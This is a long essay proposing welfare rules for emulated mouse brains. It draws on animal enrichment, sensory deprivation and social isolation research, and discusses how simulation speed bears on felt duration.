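Hobbiesiefken and colleagues compared the ball with other objects in a preference test. They joined two cages with a tube, put a different object in each and used implanted chips to record where each of 12 female mice spent her time over 46 hours. Among the foraging objects, the mice clearly preferred the lattice ball. Their preferences for climbing structures and shelters varied much more from mouse to mouse. Some mice even preferred one object to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Hobbiesiefken and colleagues recommend variety because no single item suited every mouse.

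A preference test shows which of two things an animal chooses but not how much it cares. Demand tests measure this by requiring something of the animal, usually effort, in exchange for a resource, and then increasing the requirement. Researchers class the resource as a necessity if the animal keeps getting nearly as much of it as the requirement rises, and as a luxury if consumption falls steeply.

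*Determining the value of preferred goods based on consumer demand* (Kahnau, Jaap and colleagues, 2022) describes such a test, built into a cage where mice lived as a group. A gate let one mouse at a time into a side cage, where she could drink bitter water after poking her nose into a sensor once. Plain water required one poke on the first day, two on the second and so on. After 64 days, ten of the 12 mice were still making all 64 pokes for ten seconds at the plain water, and the researchers ended the trial.

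Farmed mink provide the best-known evidence that captive breeding doesn't remove natural motivations. *Using economic techniques* describes a four-year study in which mink pushed doors weighing up to about two kilograms, more than an average mink, to reach things such as toys or a pool of water. Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001) report that the mink valued the pool most, although their ancestors had lived in captivity for more than 70 generations. The mink's level of the stress hormone cortisol rose as much when researchers shut them out of the pool as when they went without food. This agreement between behaviour and hormones is important because effort alone shows only that an animal wants something. Sherwin's mice, for example, worked to enter an empty cage, and nobody knows whether they enjoyed it.

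Both kinds of test would work in a virtual cage, but in a demand test the emulated mouse has to give something up to reach a resource. If trained controllers move her body and nobody has modelled fatigue, she can push any door without effort. She might then open every door, however heavy, and the test would make a toy look as necessary as water. If the emulation includes hunger and tiredness, making her wait is safer than making her push, because she can't eat or sleep while she waits at a door.

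Copying could also keep ageing from affecting the results. Kahnau and colleagues' mice were 10 months old when the tests began and 19 months old when they ended, so the researchers had to check that age hadn't reduced the animals' ability to work. A laboratory could start several copies of an emulated mouse from the same saved state and require a different amount of work from each. It would have to count every copy as a separate run, but most of these runs would be mild.

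### Living rodents in virtual reality

Neuroscientists have put living rats and mice into virtual environments for years, usually to study navigation. In a typical set-up, a harness holds the animal in place on a large ball. As the animal runs, the ball turns, and a computer moves the scene on the surrounding screens to match. The animal sees the scene move past and feels its legs working, but its inner ear detects no forward movement or turning, and it cannot smell the virtual walls or touch them with its whiskers.

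In 2013 Pascal Ravassard and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, recorded from the hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps an animal keep track of where it is. Many of its neurons are "place cells", which fire mainly when the animal is in one spot. About 45% of the cells were active when rats ran along a real track, but only about 20% on a virtual copy of it. The cells active on the virtual track were still selective for position. However, the firing of cells active in both running directions tended to depend on how far the rat had run, whereas on the real track it depended on where the rat was. The brain rhythm that normally speeds up as a rat runs faster was slower on the virtual track and did not vary with running speed.

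The disruption was greater when rats moved freely over a two-dimensional virtual floor. In 2015 Zahra Aghajan and colleagues, from the same laboratory, reported that the cells' preference for particular places became very weak, although the fine timing of their firing remained largely normal. Sight and leg movement were apparently not enough to produce a normal map of an open space. An important missing input seems to have been balance. In 2014 Dmitriy Aronov and David Tank at Princeton used a system that let rats turn their whole bodies, and the rats' cells mapped the virtual space much as they would a real one, although the surroundings were still only images.

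None of these experiments measured whether the animals were distressed. Kahnau and colleagues mention that rodents will walk from their home cage into a virtual reality maze by themselves, but an animal may do so for a reward whether or not it likes the maze. The recordings do show that a large part of the brain can respond abnormally to a virtual place that looks right and moves correctly.

An emulated mouse, unlike these rats, would have no real body whose signals could conflict with those of the virtual one. A programmer could give her inner ear the correct signal for every turn and make the smell of a wall grow stronger as she approached it. But the programmer might leave these signals out, since a video of the mouse would look the same without them. She might then have trouble learning where her nest was, and an elaborate cage would give her little sense of control. A laboratory could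 check for this by comparing activity in the original mouse's hippocampus in a real cage with activity in the emulation's hippocampus in a virtual copy. A mismatch would be a reason to correct the sensory signals before adding more objects to the cage.

### A rule for the virtual cage

European law requires space complex enough for a wide range of normal behaviour, and since 2010 it has required shelter or nesting material for laboratory rodents. The United States, as Cait and colleagues point out, still requires neither. A rule for the emulated mouse could use the European idea but would have to spell out what happens when she acts, which physics takes care of in a real cage:

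*The cage must let the mouse dig, build a nest, gnaw and hide. Each action must change the cage and produce the sensations it would produce in a real one. She must control some of her surroundings, and must be able to explore new things and to avoid them.*

| Requirement | What the cage needs | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Digging | Material that moves and can hold a tunnel | Measure how much she removes from a filled tube in two hours |
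| Nesting | Material she can shred, carry and feel as warm | Score the nest the next morning, then make the material harder to get |
| Gnawing | Objects that resist her teeth and wear away | Measure the wear and whether she returns |
| Hiding | A dark, enclosed shelter | See where she goes after a sudden noise |
| Control | A light, door or temperature that she can change | Compare her with a copy that gets the same changes but can't cause them |
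| Novelty | A second compartment whose contents change | See whether she enters, leaves freely and pays to return |

#### Digging and nesting

There is a strong case for letting rodents dig. Sherwin, Haug and Terkelsen (2004), in *Studies on the motivation for burrowing by laboratory mice*, found that mice were highly motivated to visit a cage where they could burrow, and recommended providing for burrowing wherever practicable. *The importance of burrowing, climbing and standing upright for laboratory rats* (2016) found that rats burrowed about 30 times a day and kept this up even as they became less active in other ways. It is less clear whether rodents need to dig or only need a burrow. An operator could settle this for the emulated mouse by giving her a finished burrow. If she kept digging, the burrow would not be an acceptable substitute for loose material.

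A laboratory would have less excuse for omitting nesting material than any other item. Novak and colleagues withheld it from their mice because it greatly reduces the stereotypic behaviour they were studying. A nest also keeps a mouse warm. *Heat or Insulation* (2012) notes that laboratories usually keep mice at 20 to 24°C, although resting mice prefer about 30°C. Providing a choice of temperatures is impractical in most real cages but would be simple in a virtual one. The operator should still supply nesting material in a warm virtual cage until tests show that the mouse has lost interest in it, since she may want to build a nest even when she doesn't need the warmth.

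Tests for digging and nest building already exist. In *Social enrichment by separated pair housing of male C57BL/6JRj mice* (2020), researchers filled a plastic bottle with 140 grams of food pellets and weighed what each mouse had dug out after two hours. They also gave the mice a square of cotton and scored the resulting nest on a six-point scale the next morning. *Validation of a non-food or water motivated effort-based foraging task* (2024) describes a box for measuring how much a mouse wants to build, in which mice pull paper through holes of different sizes and carry it home through a tube. In software, the nest score should depend partly on whether the nest warms the emulated mouse's modelled skin, because a nest that only looks good would serve no purpose.

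#### Gnawing and hiding

The evidence for gnawing is weaker. Cait and colleagues included it among the natural activities that enrichment allows, but they could not separate its effects from those of exploring and other activities. It belongs in the rule mainly because the emulated brain would presumably still have the urge to gnaw, and a block of virtual wood is easy to provide. Hiding has better support, since Würbel links a lack of shelter, among other things, to stereotypic behaviour. The shelter has to block the light and sound that the mouse can sense, and the operator should not be able to start a procedure while the mouse is inside.

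#### Control and novelty

Testing whether control matters is harder, because a mouse that can switch on a light also gets more changes in light than one that can't. The operator could run two copies of an emulated mouse, one with a working switch and the other with a switch that does nothing, and give both the same changes in light. If the copy without control became more fearful or less active than the other in several such pairs, that would be good evidence that control mattered to the mouse, and the code should require more of it.

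Novelty needs more care because it can frighten an animal. Mellor and colleagues recommend balancing novelty with predictability, and Cait and colleagues treated frequent replacement of objects as a possible source of fear. Würbel's schedule of one new item twice a week is a reasonable starting point if the operator counts days as the mouse experiences them. New items should appear in a second compartment, so she can inspect them and retreat to an unchanged nest. The compartment would also give her another place to visit, which Sherwin's mice were willing to work for.

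#### What counts as passing

Mice differ too much for a code to set a single passing score on welfare tests for all emulated mice. One mouse may climb a rope all night while another ignores it, and *Welfare Assessment of Female BALB/c Mice Housed with Different Environmental Enrichment Materials* (2026) found that welfare measures varied with the type and combination of materials. The fairest comparison for an emulated mouse is the mouse she came from. A code should therefore require the laboratory to run the same tests on the living mouse, in an enriched cage, before recording and mapping her brain.

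Judging the virtual cage by how the mouse uses it would also reduce the computation needed. A programmer could use material coarser than real sawdust as long as the emulated mouse dug in it about as much as the original mouse did and her touch neurons responded similarly.

If the emulated animal did not dig at all, the operator would have to find out why. The material might be wrong, the body's controllers might not support digging, or the emulation might have lost the original animal's urge to dig. The laboratory could test the first two by changing the material and checking whether her brain was sending digging commands that the body ignored. If it was, that would mean she was trying to dig and could not, which is the kind of frustration that enrichment is supposed to prevent. The laboratory should then pause the run until it had repaired the body.

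## Minimum sensory input and social contact

An emulated mouse can't benefit from a virtual cage it can't sense, and even in the best cage it is alone unless someone adds another mouse. A welfare code therefore needs minimum standards for both sensory input and social contact. Researchers have studied deprivation in people and animals since the 1950s, but they often removed several things at once. For example, Keller (1959), in *Bimodal Effects of Sensory Deprivation*, kept rats in the dark with masked sound, little room to move and no other rats. If rats do badly under such conditions, researchers can't tell which condition caused the harm. That matters for emulations because they could easily experience one of these conditions without the others.

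| Condition | In a living subject | In an emulated mouse |
|---|---|---|
| No input | Darkness and silence, though the body still sends signals | A brain model running without a body |
| Monotonous input | Constant foggy light and a steady hum | Sensory signals fixed at one value |
| No control over input | Sights and sounds that the subject's actions don't affect | A replayed recording of what a mouse once sensed |
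| No company | Living alone in an ordinary room | One mouse in a good virtual cage |

### Darkness and monotony

The best-known sensory deprivation experiments began at McGill University in Montreal in 1951, and Bexton, Heron and Scott published the first results in 1954. Time's *Twilight of the Brain* reports that students earned $20 a day for lying on a soft bed in a soundproofed cubicle, wearing goggles that let through only a foggy glow and cardboard gauntlets over thick gloves. Many became confused, solved problems badly and saw things that weren't there.

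Doane (1955), in *Changes in Visual Function with Perceptual Isolation*, repeated the experiment with 13 men who stayed for two to five days. Nine had hallucinations, which started after about 31 hours on average and ranged from streaks of light to landscapes and groups of people. Doane then put five men who were hallucinating into complete darkness. The images became more vivid for a few minutes, but within two hours they had disappeared in three men and faded considerably in the other two. Four more volunteers wore the translucent mask but could walk about, talk and listen to the radio. Two of them still hallucinated, one for the first time on a walk outdoors. Featureless light seems to have caused more of the hallucinations than darkness or loneliness.

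The McGill groups were small, and the US Army paid for a much larger study. *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation* (Myers, Murphy and colleagues, 1966) randomly assigned 176 volunteer soldiers to four days in a dark, quiet cubicle and compared them with an equal number who lived normally. The isolated men were bored and restless and lost track of time, and more than a third asked to leave early. They did worse than the other men on complex mental tasks but better on simple ones. They also wanted more to hear meaningful sound and were more annoyed by meaningless noise. But the men who had lived normally reported equally vivid images after a short time in the dark, so seeing such images is not good evidence that deprivation has harmed someone.

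The review *Efectos conductuales y fisiológicos de la privación senso-perceptiva prolongada* (Zubek, 1972) also casts doubt on the most dramatic McGill results. After leaving the cubicle, the McGill students saw walls bend and people grow and shrink, but other laboratories did not find these effects, even after 14 days of monotony.

Zubek also describes an experiment that tried to separate the effects of confinement, reduced stimulation and lack of visitors. One group spent a week shut in a small room with pictures, books, radio, television and visitors. Another had the same room with instrumental music and hundreds of slides to look at, but no visitors. The researchers compared both groups with people who had spent a week in monotonous light and noise. Confinement alone accounted for about half of the slowing in brain waves, and reduced stimulation for the rest. Reduced stimulation also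 caused nearly all of the trouble with thinking. Lack of visitors had no measurable effect on brain waves or thinking, though it made restlessness and odd experiences more common. The participants were volunteers, and none was isolated for more than a week, so the experiment provides little evidence about longer or involuntary isolation.

In another of Zubek's experiments, people who exercised during a week of monotony had almost none of the usual problems with thinking and coordination, but they quit just as often as people who didn't exercise. An emulated mouse with a working body could produce some of her own stimulation by moving, which is one reason to give her a body even if her cage is temporarily bare.

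### Why an hour of floating can be pleasant

Some people pay for sensory deprivation in the form of flotation therapy, in which they lie in a dark, quiet pool of water at skin temperature, with enough Epsom salt to keep them afloat. *Examining the short-term anxiolytic and antidepressant effect of Floatation-REST* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2018) tested it on 50 people with anxiety disorders, who floated for up to an hour and could keep the lights on or get out whenever they liked. Their anxiety fell sharply, but the study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from expecting to feel better.

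*A randomized controlled safety and feasibility trial of floatation-REST* (Garland, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 75 anxious and depressed people to six sessions of floating for an hour, floating for as long as they chose up to two hours, or resting in a reclining chair. People who could choose how long to float did so for 75 minutes on average, compared with 53 minutes for those offered an hour. There were no serious adverse events, and good experiences were more common than bad ones. The trial excluded anyone who felt uncomfortable in water, so the results apply to people who were likely to tolerate floating.

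Expectations probably explain part of the difference from the early experiments. UBC's *Suedfeld's Research Involving Extreme & Unusual Environments* describes how the psychologist Peter Suedfeld found that parts of the standard procedure were stressful in themselves. A "panic button" led people to expect something frightening, and restricting their movement was stressful whatever they could see or hear.

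Duration matters at least as much. The McGill students and the soldiers had also volunteered and could leave, yet many found a few days of deprivation very unpleasant. Choice makes a short period easier to enjoy but doesn't make a long one harmless. An emulated mouse can't volunteer, and she doesn't know when an experiment will end. The nearest equivalent to a float would be a dark, quiet chamber that she could enter and leave as she pleased. Frequent use would be a reason to keep the chamber, but it would not justify locking her in.

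### Age and control

Deprivation can do much more damage early in life. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed one of a kitten's eyelids shut for its first two or three months. When they opened the eye, almost none of the cells they recorded in the visual cortex responded to it. Kittens were most vulnerable between about four and eight weeks of age, when even a few days of closure had an effect. Closing an adult cat's eye for three months had no comparable effect. When they closed both of a kitten's eyes instead, many cells still responded to light, so part of the damage from closing one eye came from the open eye taking over connections that the closed one was not using.

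Richard Held and Alan Hein showed in 1963 that kittens also need some control over what they see. They raised pairs of kittens in the dark, except for up to three hours a day in a striped drum. One kitten walked around the drum, and its movements turned a carousel that carried the other, so both saw much the same thing. The kittens that walked learned to avoid a steep drop, but the carried kittens learned this only after a couple of days of moving about freely.

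The example mouse was an adult when the laboratory recorded her brain, so she has passed the most sensitive period. An emulation of a newborn mouse would need much stricter rules if the model's connections could change with experience. If they were fixed, deprivation could not damage the animal's development, but the animal might still suffer while deprived.

Held and Hein's carousel also shows the problem with using recorded sensory input, even though it would be easy to supply. A laboratory could record everything that reaches a mouse's eyes, ears, nose and whiskers for a day and play it to the emulation. The input would be rich and varied, but nothing the emulated mouse did would change it. Her senses would contradict her movements throughout the day, for example when she turned her head left but the recorded mouse had turned right.

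### Isolated monkeys, mice and people

In the most severe experiments on social contact, reported in 1965, Harry Harlow and his colleagues raised rhesus monkeys alone from birth in closed chambers for three, six or twelve months. Most of those isolated for three months recovered quickly, though one refused to eat and died. Those isolated for six months played very little with other monkeys afterwards. Those isolated for a year showed almost no social behaviour, and the researchers stopped putting them with normally raised monkeys because those monkeys attacked them. The chambers also gave the monkeys little to see or do, so lack of company was not the only cause of the damage. In 1971 Harlow and Stephen Suomi reported that monkeys isolated for six months recovered much of their social behaviour after spending time with younger, normal monkeys.

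Mice are also most vulnerable to isolation when young. In 2012 Manabu Makinodan and colleagues isolated mice for two weeks immediately after weaning. The mice grew up less sociable and had thinner insulation around some nerve fibres in the front of the brain, and living in a group again did not repair this. Isolation that started two weeks later had no such effect. In 2018 Moriel Zelikowsky and colleagues found that two weeks alone made adult mice more aggressive and their fear more persistent, while a single day did not. Tomova (2020) cites experiments in which a day alone altered dopamine neurons in the midbrain and made adult mice seek company, but she notes that scientists dispute how closely this resembles human loneliness.

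Tomova compared isolation with fasting in 40 healthy adults with active social lives. Each spent ten hours alone without email, social media or fiction, and on another day went ten hours without food. After the day alone, 36 of the 40 felt lonelier than before, and on average the group was less happy and wanted company more. Participants then looked at pictures of food, flowers and people enjoying themselves together while a scanner measured their brain activity.

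The main reported result was that isolation produces a craving like hunger, but the evidence is mixed. In a part of the midbrain that responds to rewards, pictures of company had a stronger effect after isolation than after fasting, but the difference was not significant in the region that the team had defined by anatomy. Compared with an ordinary day, neither isolation nor fasting clearly raised the response to what was missing. Instead, the response to food fell after isolation and the response to company fell after fasting, as if the brain were responding to a narrower range of things. The questionnaires are more convincing than the scans, and they show that a single day of imposed isolation is unpleasant for most sociable people, even when they know when it will end.

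### Solitary confinement

Prisons isolate people for much longer. Maureen O'Keefe and colleagues followed 247 men in Colorado's prisons for about a year and reported the results in 2010. Some of the men were in solitary confinement, and others were in the general prison population or in a prison for people with mental illness. The men in solitary started with more psychological symptoms than other prisoners, but on average they improved slightly at first and did not get worse over the year.

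Critics, including the psychiatrists Stuart Grassian and Terry Kupers and the psychologist Craig Haney, argued that the study could not support that conclusion. Many of the men had spent time in isolation cells before their first test, so the researchers may have missed the worst of the decline. Some men in the comparison group also spent time in solitary during the year. The researchers relied mainly on questionnaires, which prisoners may have had reasons not to answer honestly, and made little use of records of breakdowns and suicide attempts. These serious faults make the finding of little deterioration unreliable, but they don't show how much deterioration there was.

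Later reviews disagree less than the argument over Colorado might suggest. Robert Morgan and colleagues pooled earlier studies in 2016 and found that solitary confinement did small to moderate harm, which they considered similar to the effect of imprisonment in general. In 2020 Mimosa Luigi and colleagues combined 13 studies and found that it was associated with a moderate increase in psychological symptoms, more self-harm and a higher risk of death, especially by suicide. Prisons often put people in solitary because they are already disturbed or violent, so comparisons between prisoners can't fully separate cause from effect. But a 2014 study of New York City's jails by Fatos Kaba and colleagues found that about 7% of admissions involved solitary confinement, and that these accounted for more than half of all acts of self-harm. The association remained strong after the researchers allowed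 for serious mental illness, age and length of stay.

Solitary confinement combines isolation with monotony and a lack of control, since guards usually decide when a prisoner eats, washes or sees daylight. The prison studies are therefore evidence about the combined effect of all three. An emulated mouse alone in a bare virtual cage would be in a similar position, but one alone in a good cage would be better off.

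### The Nelson Mandela Rules

The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Nelson Mandela Rules, its minimum standards for the treatment of prisoners, in 2015. They define solitary confinement as "22 hours or more a day without meaningful human contact", and call it prolonged if it lasts more than 15 consecutive days. They prohibit prolonged or indefinite solitary confinement, and allow shorter periods only in exceptional cases, as a last resort and subject to independent review. They also prohibit cells that are always dark or always lit.

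The rules do not define meaningful contact. Experts who met at the University of Essex in 2016 proposed that it should be face to face, more than fleeting, and allow for empathy between the people involved, so a guard pushing a tray through a hatch would not count.

The 15-day limit comes from a 2011 report by Juan Méndez, then the UN's special rapporteur on torture. He admitted that any limit was somewhat arbitrary, but chose 15 days because the research he reviewed suggested that some of the harm could become irreversible after that. The rules are guidance, but New York State passed a law in 2021 that sets a 15-day limit for its prisons and jails.

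Hours without contact are easy to count in emulations, because software can log every second that two mice spend within reach of each other. But the limits used for human prisoners are too high for mice. A prisoner can legally be alone for up to 22 hours a day without being in solitary confinement, whereas female mice living together sleep in a shared nest for much of the day. Fifteen days is also too long, since Zelikowsky's mice had become more aggressive and fearful after two weeks. A separate problem is how to count days for an emulation that runs faster or slower than a living mouse.

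### A brain model without a body

No living subject has ever been entirely without sensory input. Zubek points out that even a person floating in a dark tank can hear their own breathing and heartbeat. A brain model could be the first subject with no input at all. Researchers can check a model against neural recordings before giving it a body, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that interactive environments are not yet standard practice. The first working model of a whole mouse brain may therefore run for some time with nothing connected to its sensory nerves.

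Such a model might feel nothing. In the simplified fly brain that Eon used, no neuron fires until somebody stimulates one, so the model is inactive without input. A more detailed mouse model would probably have activity of its own, as living brains do, and that activity might be distressing. Doane reviewed what happens when a brain loses input it is used to. In one list of 1,576 amputations, nearly 93% of patients still felt the missing limb. One surgeon reported pain in up to three-quarters of phantom limbs, though another estimate was much lower. Some elderly patients became delirious after surgeons bandaged their eyes for cataract operations.

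Doane's explanation was that nerve cells become oversensitive when they lose their normal input. If so, a mouse brain modeled without a body might still feel as if it had one, and the feeling might be painful. The risk depends on how much biology the model includes, because a model with fixed connections and simple neurons may have no way to become oversensitive. Since a model without a body can't show distress, the laboratory would have to monitor the simulated versions of the pathways that carry pain in a living mouse and stop the run if they became unusually active.

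The simplest precaution is to connect the body first. If the model included the brainstem circuits that control sleep, the laboratory could start it in deep sleep or anaesthesia, check that signals from the virtual skin, muscles and inner ear were arriving, and only then let the mouse wake. Tests that need no body could run while the mouse was unconscious or last only a few seconds.

### Scripted companions

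The easiest way to give an emulated mouse company is to write a program that looks, smells and moves like another mouse. Living animals respond to substitutes. In 2004 Ana da Costa and colleagues left sheep alone in a dark barn and found that photographs of sheep's faces calmed them more than pictures of goats or triangles. In a 2018 experiment by Laleh Quinn and colleagues, rats that had met two small robots were more likely to free the friendlier one from a trap.

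A substitute for another animal can apparently provide comfort or stimulation without providing everything the animal would. Harlow's infant monkeys clung to a cloth-covered model of a mother even when a wire one supplied their milk, and they ran to the cloth one when frightened. But monkeys that grew up with only a cloth mother were still socially abnormal as adults. In 1975 William Mason and Gershon Berkson reported that infants raised with a stationary model commonly developed habitual rocking, while those raised with a moving one did not.

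Nobody knows exactly what a substitute for social contact has to provide, even for people. NCCIH's *New Study Shows Similarities in Brain's Craving Responses* (2020), a US health agency's summary of Tomova's experiment, says the next question is how much and what kind of contact would end the craving. Medical Xpress (2020) adds that the team did not yet know whether video calls would help.

Kent raises two objections to simulated company, both about emulated people. It may be impossible to simulate the experience of meeting other people without simulating the people themselves. Even if it were possible, someone might argue that a life based on such a deception has no value, however happy the emulated person is. He answers both objections by proposing to emulate a whole community whose members really interact.

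The objection that a scripted companion deceives the animal is weak for a mouse. She probably has no belief about whether her companion has experiences, so she has nothing to be wrong about. She can notice whether the other mouse is warm, smells right and reacts when she sniffs or grooms it, and an unresponsive companion would be bad for her because it failed to do these things. An emulated person could wrongly believe that a scripted companion cares about them, and might confide in it or make sacrifices for it, so they should at least know which companions are scripted.

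Kent's other objection applies to mice as well. The more complete the companion is, the more likely it is to be sentient and to need protection itself. A set of rules for sniffing, huddling and moving away when pushed is very unlikely to feel anything. A model of another mouse's whole brain might, in which case the code should treat it as a second emulation rather than as equipment.

A laboratory could test a scripted companion by running three copies of the emulated mouse from the same saved state, one alone, one with the script and one with another emulated mouse. If being alone changes the activity of her midbrain neurons, as it does in living mice, the script should prevent that change about as well as the emulated companion does. The researchers should also check whether she works as hard to reach the script as to reach another emulated mouse, shares a nest with it and stays interested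 for weeks, since a script that works for an afternoon may later become predictable.

### A rule on input and company

European law already requires laboratories to house animals in stable groups unless the species is naturally solitary. If an animal has to live alone, the period must be as short as possible, and it should still be able to see, hear, smell or touch others. A rule for the emulated mouse can start from that and add what biology provides for a living mouse:

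*While the mouse is awake, signals must reach her brain from her body and from every sense the original mouse had. The signals must vary, and they must change when she acts. She must live with a compatible mouse, or with a substitute that has passed a test against one. A laboratory may withdraw input or company only for an approved experiment, and must count the time as she experiences it.*

The code should address every sense, because programmers are likely to begin with vision, which is easy to show on a screen. Mice are active mainly at night and depend heavily on smell and on their whiskers. They are used to twelve hours of darkness a day but not to a cage without smells. Rats behave abnormally for months after surgeons remove the part of the brain that first processes smell, although the loss of smell may not be the only cause, since the rats also lose brain tissue. The code should therefore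 require a laboratory that omits a sense to show that the omission does not distress the emulated mouse.

Experiments on mice suggest two limits on isolation. Separation for up to a day could count as a mild procedure, since it makes a mouse seek company but did not cause lasting aggression or fear in Zelikowsky's experiment. Longer separation should need specific approval and a scientific reason, and no run should isolate an emulation for close to two weeks. Both limits are provisional, because the studies used particular strains and few tested durations between one day and two weeks. An emulation of a newly weaned mouse should not live alone at all.

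There is less evidence for a limit on sensory deprivation. Many people enjoy an hour in a flotation tank, but they choose it and can stop. Nobody has tested whether mice would choose it, so the code should not allow any period of deprivation as routine. A laboratory that wanted to remove a mouse's sensory signals or hold them constant would have to start with a few minutes, watch her behaviour and brain activity for signs of distress, and extend the time only if it found none.

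The laboratory should also check that companions are compatible. Female mice usually live together peacefully, but unfamiliar males often fight, and an emulated mouse might reject a companion for reasons the programmer had not foreseen. One possible companion is a copy of the mouse herself. Mice of an inbred strain are almost identical genetically and share cages without trouble, and two copies would start to differ as soon as they had different experiences. But nobody knows how a mouse would react to another with exactly her scent and habits, so the laboratory should give the copies separate nests and an escape route at first.

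Adding a second emulated mouse as a companion conflicts with the principle of reduction, but the laboratory could often avoid this by pairing mice it already planned to run. Two copies in an experiment could keep each other company, as living laboratory mice do. The researchers would then analyse each pair as one unit, because the mice in it affect each other.

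## Limits on running speed

If a code lets a laboratory isolate an emulated mouse for up to a day, it has to define a day, because the program may not run at the speed of a living brain. The speed ratio, r, is the number of seconds of simulated brain time that pass in one second of clock time:

brain time = r × clock time

The emulation keeps pace with a living mouse at r = 1 and takes ten seconds to simulate one second of brain activity at r = 0.1. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson expects emulated people to run at many speeds, and calls one at r = 1,000 a "kilo-em" and one at r = 0.001 a "milli-em".

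Brain time is easy to measure by counting the steps in which the program advances the brain. Each step is often a tenth of a millisecond, in which case 10,000 steps make one second of brain time. The speed may vary as the computer gets busier, so a log should record the number of steps rather than rely on an average value of r.

At r = 1,000, ordinary lengths of time change a great deal:

| Period | Clock time | Brain time |
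|---|---|---|
| Delay in a signal from outside | 1 second | 16.7 minutes |
| The 15-day limit on solitary confinement | 21.6 minutes | 15 days |
| Night with no staff, 5 p.m. to 8 a.m. | 15 hours | 1.7 years |
| A mouse's two-year life | 17.5 hours | 2 years |
| Gap between yearly inspections | 1 year | 1,000 years |

An inspector who came once a year would miss about 500 mouse lifetimes between visits. Even the laboratory's own staff could miss most of a lifetime. If a fault began to cause the mouse pain just after they went home, she could experience 1.7 years of pain before they came back.

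### How fast brain models run

Large brain models are still much slower than brains. In 2013, a Japanese supercomputer took 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity in 1.73 billion simplified neurons, or about 0.0004 times real speed. The mouse cortex simulation that ran on the Fugaku supercomputer in 2025 needed about 32 seconds for each second of activity, or 0.03 times real speed. At that rate, simulating a mouse's two-year life would take 64 years.

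Small models can already run fast. Heidelberg University's BrainScaleS-2 chip, which imitates 512 neurons with analogue circuits, runs about a thousand times faster than living cells. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a single graphics processor can simulate a whole insect-scale nervous system. For mammal brains, they think the main obstacles are memory and the speed of connections between processors rather than arithmetic.

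Communication between machines would make r = 1,000 especially hard to reach. If a signal takes a millisecond to travel between two modelled neurons on different machines, the machines have to exchange data at least once per millisecond of brain time. At r = 1,000, that is once per microsecond of real time, which is roughly how long one message takes between computers in a fast cluster. The first emulated mouse will probably run slower than a living one, but later emulations could be much faster because electronic circuits can carry signals millions of times faster than neurons do (Mogensen, *Welfare and Felt Duration*, 2025).

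### Brain time and felt duration

The speed ratio gives the amount of brain activity, but not how long that activity feels to the mouse, which Mogensen calls felt duration. He distinguishes this from judged duration, which is a belief about how much time has passed. Someone who is in pain for six minutes is no better off if they think it was five.

The usual argument for equating felt duration with brain time is that a change of speed makes no difference from the inside. Mogensen illustrates it with a woman called Simone. Probes record all her neural activity from birth, and after her death people use the recording to simulate her life. One run takes less than an hour and another takes decades. Both perform the same computations, so they presumably contain the same experiences, and neither simulated Simone can tell how fast her simulation is running. Many people conclude that her pains are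 equally bad in both. Mogensen says that Shulman and Bostrom (2020) rely on this intuition in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* when they argue that digital minds could have a superhuman capacity for welfare.

Mogensen rejects the conclusion. He imagines two minds with almost no memory, one that feels a constant pain for one second and another that feels the same pain for two seconds. Neither mind could tell at any moment which of the two it was, yet the longer pain is surely worse. He also thinks that identical computations prove little, because an abstract description of a computation leaves out how long each step takes. Experience happens in time, so the description may omit something important.

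These replies weaken the argument but don't establish that clock time is what counts. A living brain in pain for two seconds also has about twice as much activity as one in pain for one second, so the example can't separate the effect of clock time from the effect of brain activity. The distinction matters because a long run involves more brain activity than a slow one.

Mogensen also asks what felt duration could consist of. According to one theory, it depends on how fast someone's thoughts run compared with events around them. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said that the few seconds before the car stopped seemed like five minutes, perhaps because the student was thinking unusually fast. Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe a similar mismatch in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, quoted in Tomasik's *Sentience and clock speed* (2011). An emulated person who runs at r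 = 1,000 and watches the world through a video camera would see it slowed down a thousandfold. A cup that fell off a table would seem to take more than six minutes to reach the floor. But a mouse in a virtual cage would notice nothing unusual, because the cage speeds up with her. Mogensen argues that a pain is not worse merely because the person's thoughts move faster than the world.

Another theory is that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and that felt duration is the number of frames. An emulation at r = 1,000 would have a thousand times as many frames per second as the original brain, so its felt duration would match its brain time. Mogensen doubts that the number of frames matters in itself. A mind with continuous experience would have no frames to count, but eight hours of pain would still be worse for it than one second.

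He allows that extra frames might matter if people are briefly unconscious between them, and if a faster mind has shorter gaps but frames of the same length. More of each second would then contain pain. If x is the length of a frame and y the length of a gap, this could make a second of pain at most 1 + y/x times as bad. With frames of 10 milliseconds and gaps of 90, the limit is ten, however high r is. In an emulation, the frames would presumably shrink along with the gaps, so on this account a second of pain would be no worse than in a slower mind.

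If the harm of pain depends on how long it lasts in clock time, speeding up a painful experiment would reduce the harm and slowing it down would increase it. At 1,000 times real time, an hour of pain would be over in 3.6 seconds. At the speed of the Fugaku model, a minute of pain would last 32 minutes.

Clock time is an awkward measure for software, however. A slow run may consist of short bursts of calculation with waiting in between, and the mouse presumably feels nothing while the program waits. The clock time spent in pain would then depend on how the computer scheduled its work, which is an odd basis for measuring suffering. Brain time looks like the better measure, but since the matter is unsettled, a cautious code would apply its limits on pain to brain time or clock time, whichever was longer.

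### What flicker tests reveal

Living animals may also differ in how fast they experience time. In a 2020 report for the research group Rethink Priorities, Jason Schukraft estimated that there is about a 70% chance of morally relevant differences between species. He estimated that the fastest species has at most a hundred times as many subjective moments per second as the slowest, with humans near the middle, and that songbirds and honeybees have two to ten times as many as humans.

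Some of the evidence comes from critical flicker-fusion frequency, the rate at which a flashing light begins to look steady. *Metabolic rate and body size are linked with perception of temporal information* (Healy, McNally and colleagues, 2013) compiles values for 34 vertebrates, including 14 flashes a second for the European eel, 39 for the brown rat, 60 for humans and 120 for a ground squirrel. Values were highest in small animals with a fast metabolism that are active in bright light. *Some animals "see the world" more quickly than others* (Trinity College Dublin, 2026) describes a larger study by some of the same researchers. It covered 237 species and found that flying animals had values about twice as high as those that don't fly.

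One could try to convert these values into felt time. Rethink Priorities' *Research summary* suggests that a leatherback turtle, whose value is a quarter of a human's, might see the world as if it were sped up fourfold. By the same reasoning, an hour would feel like 39 minutes to a rat.

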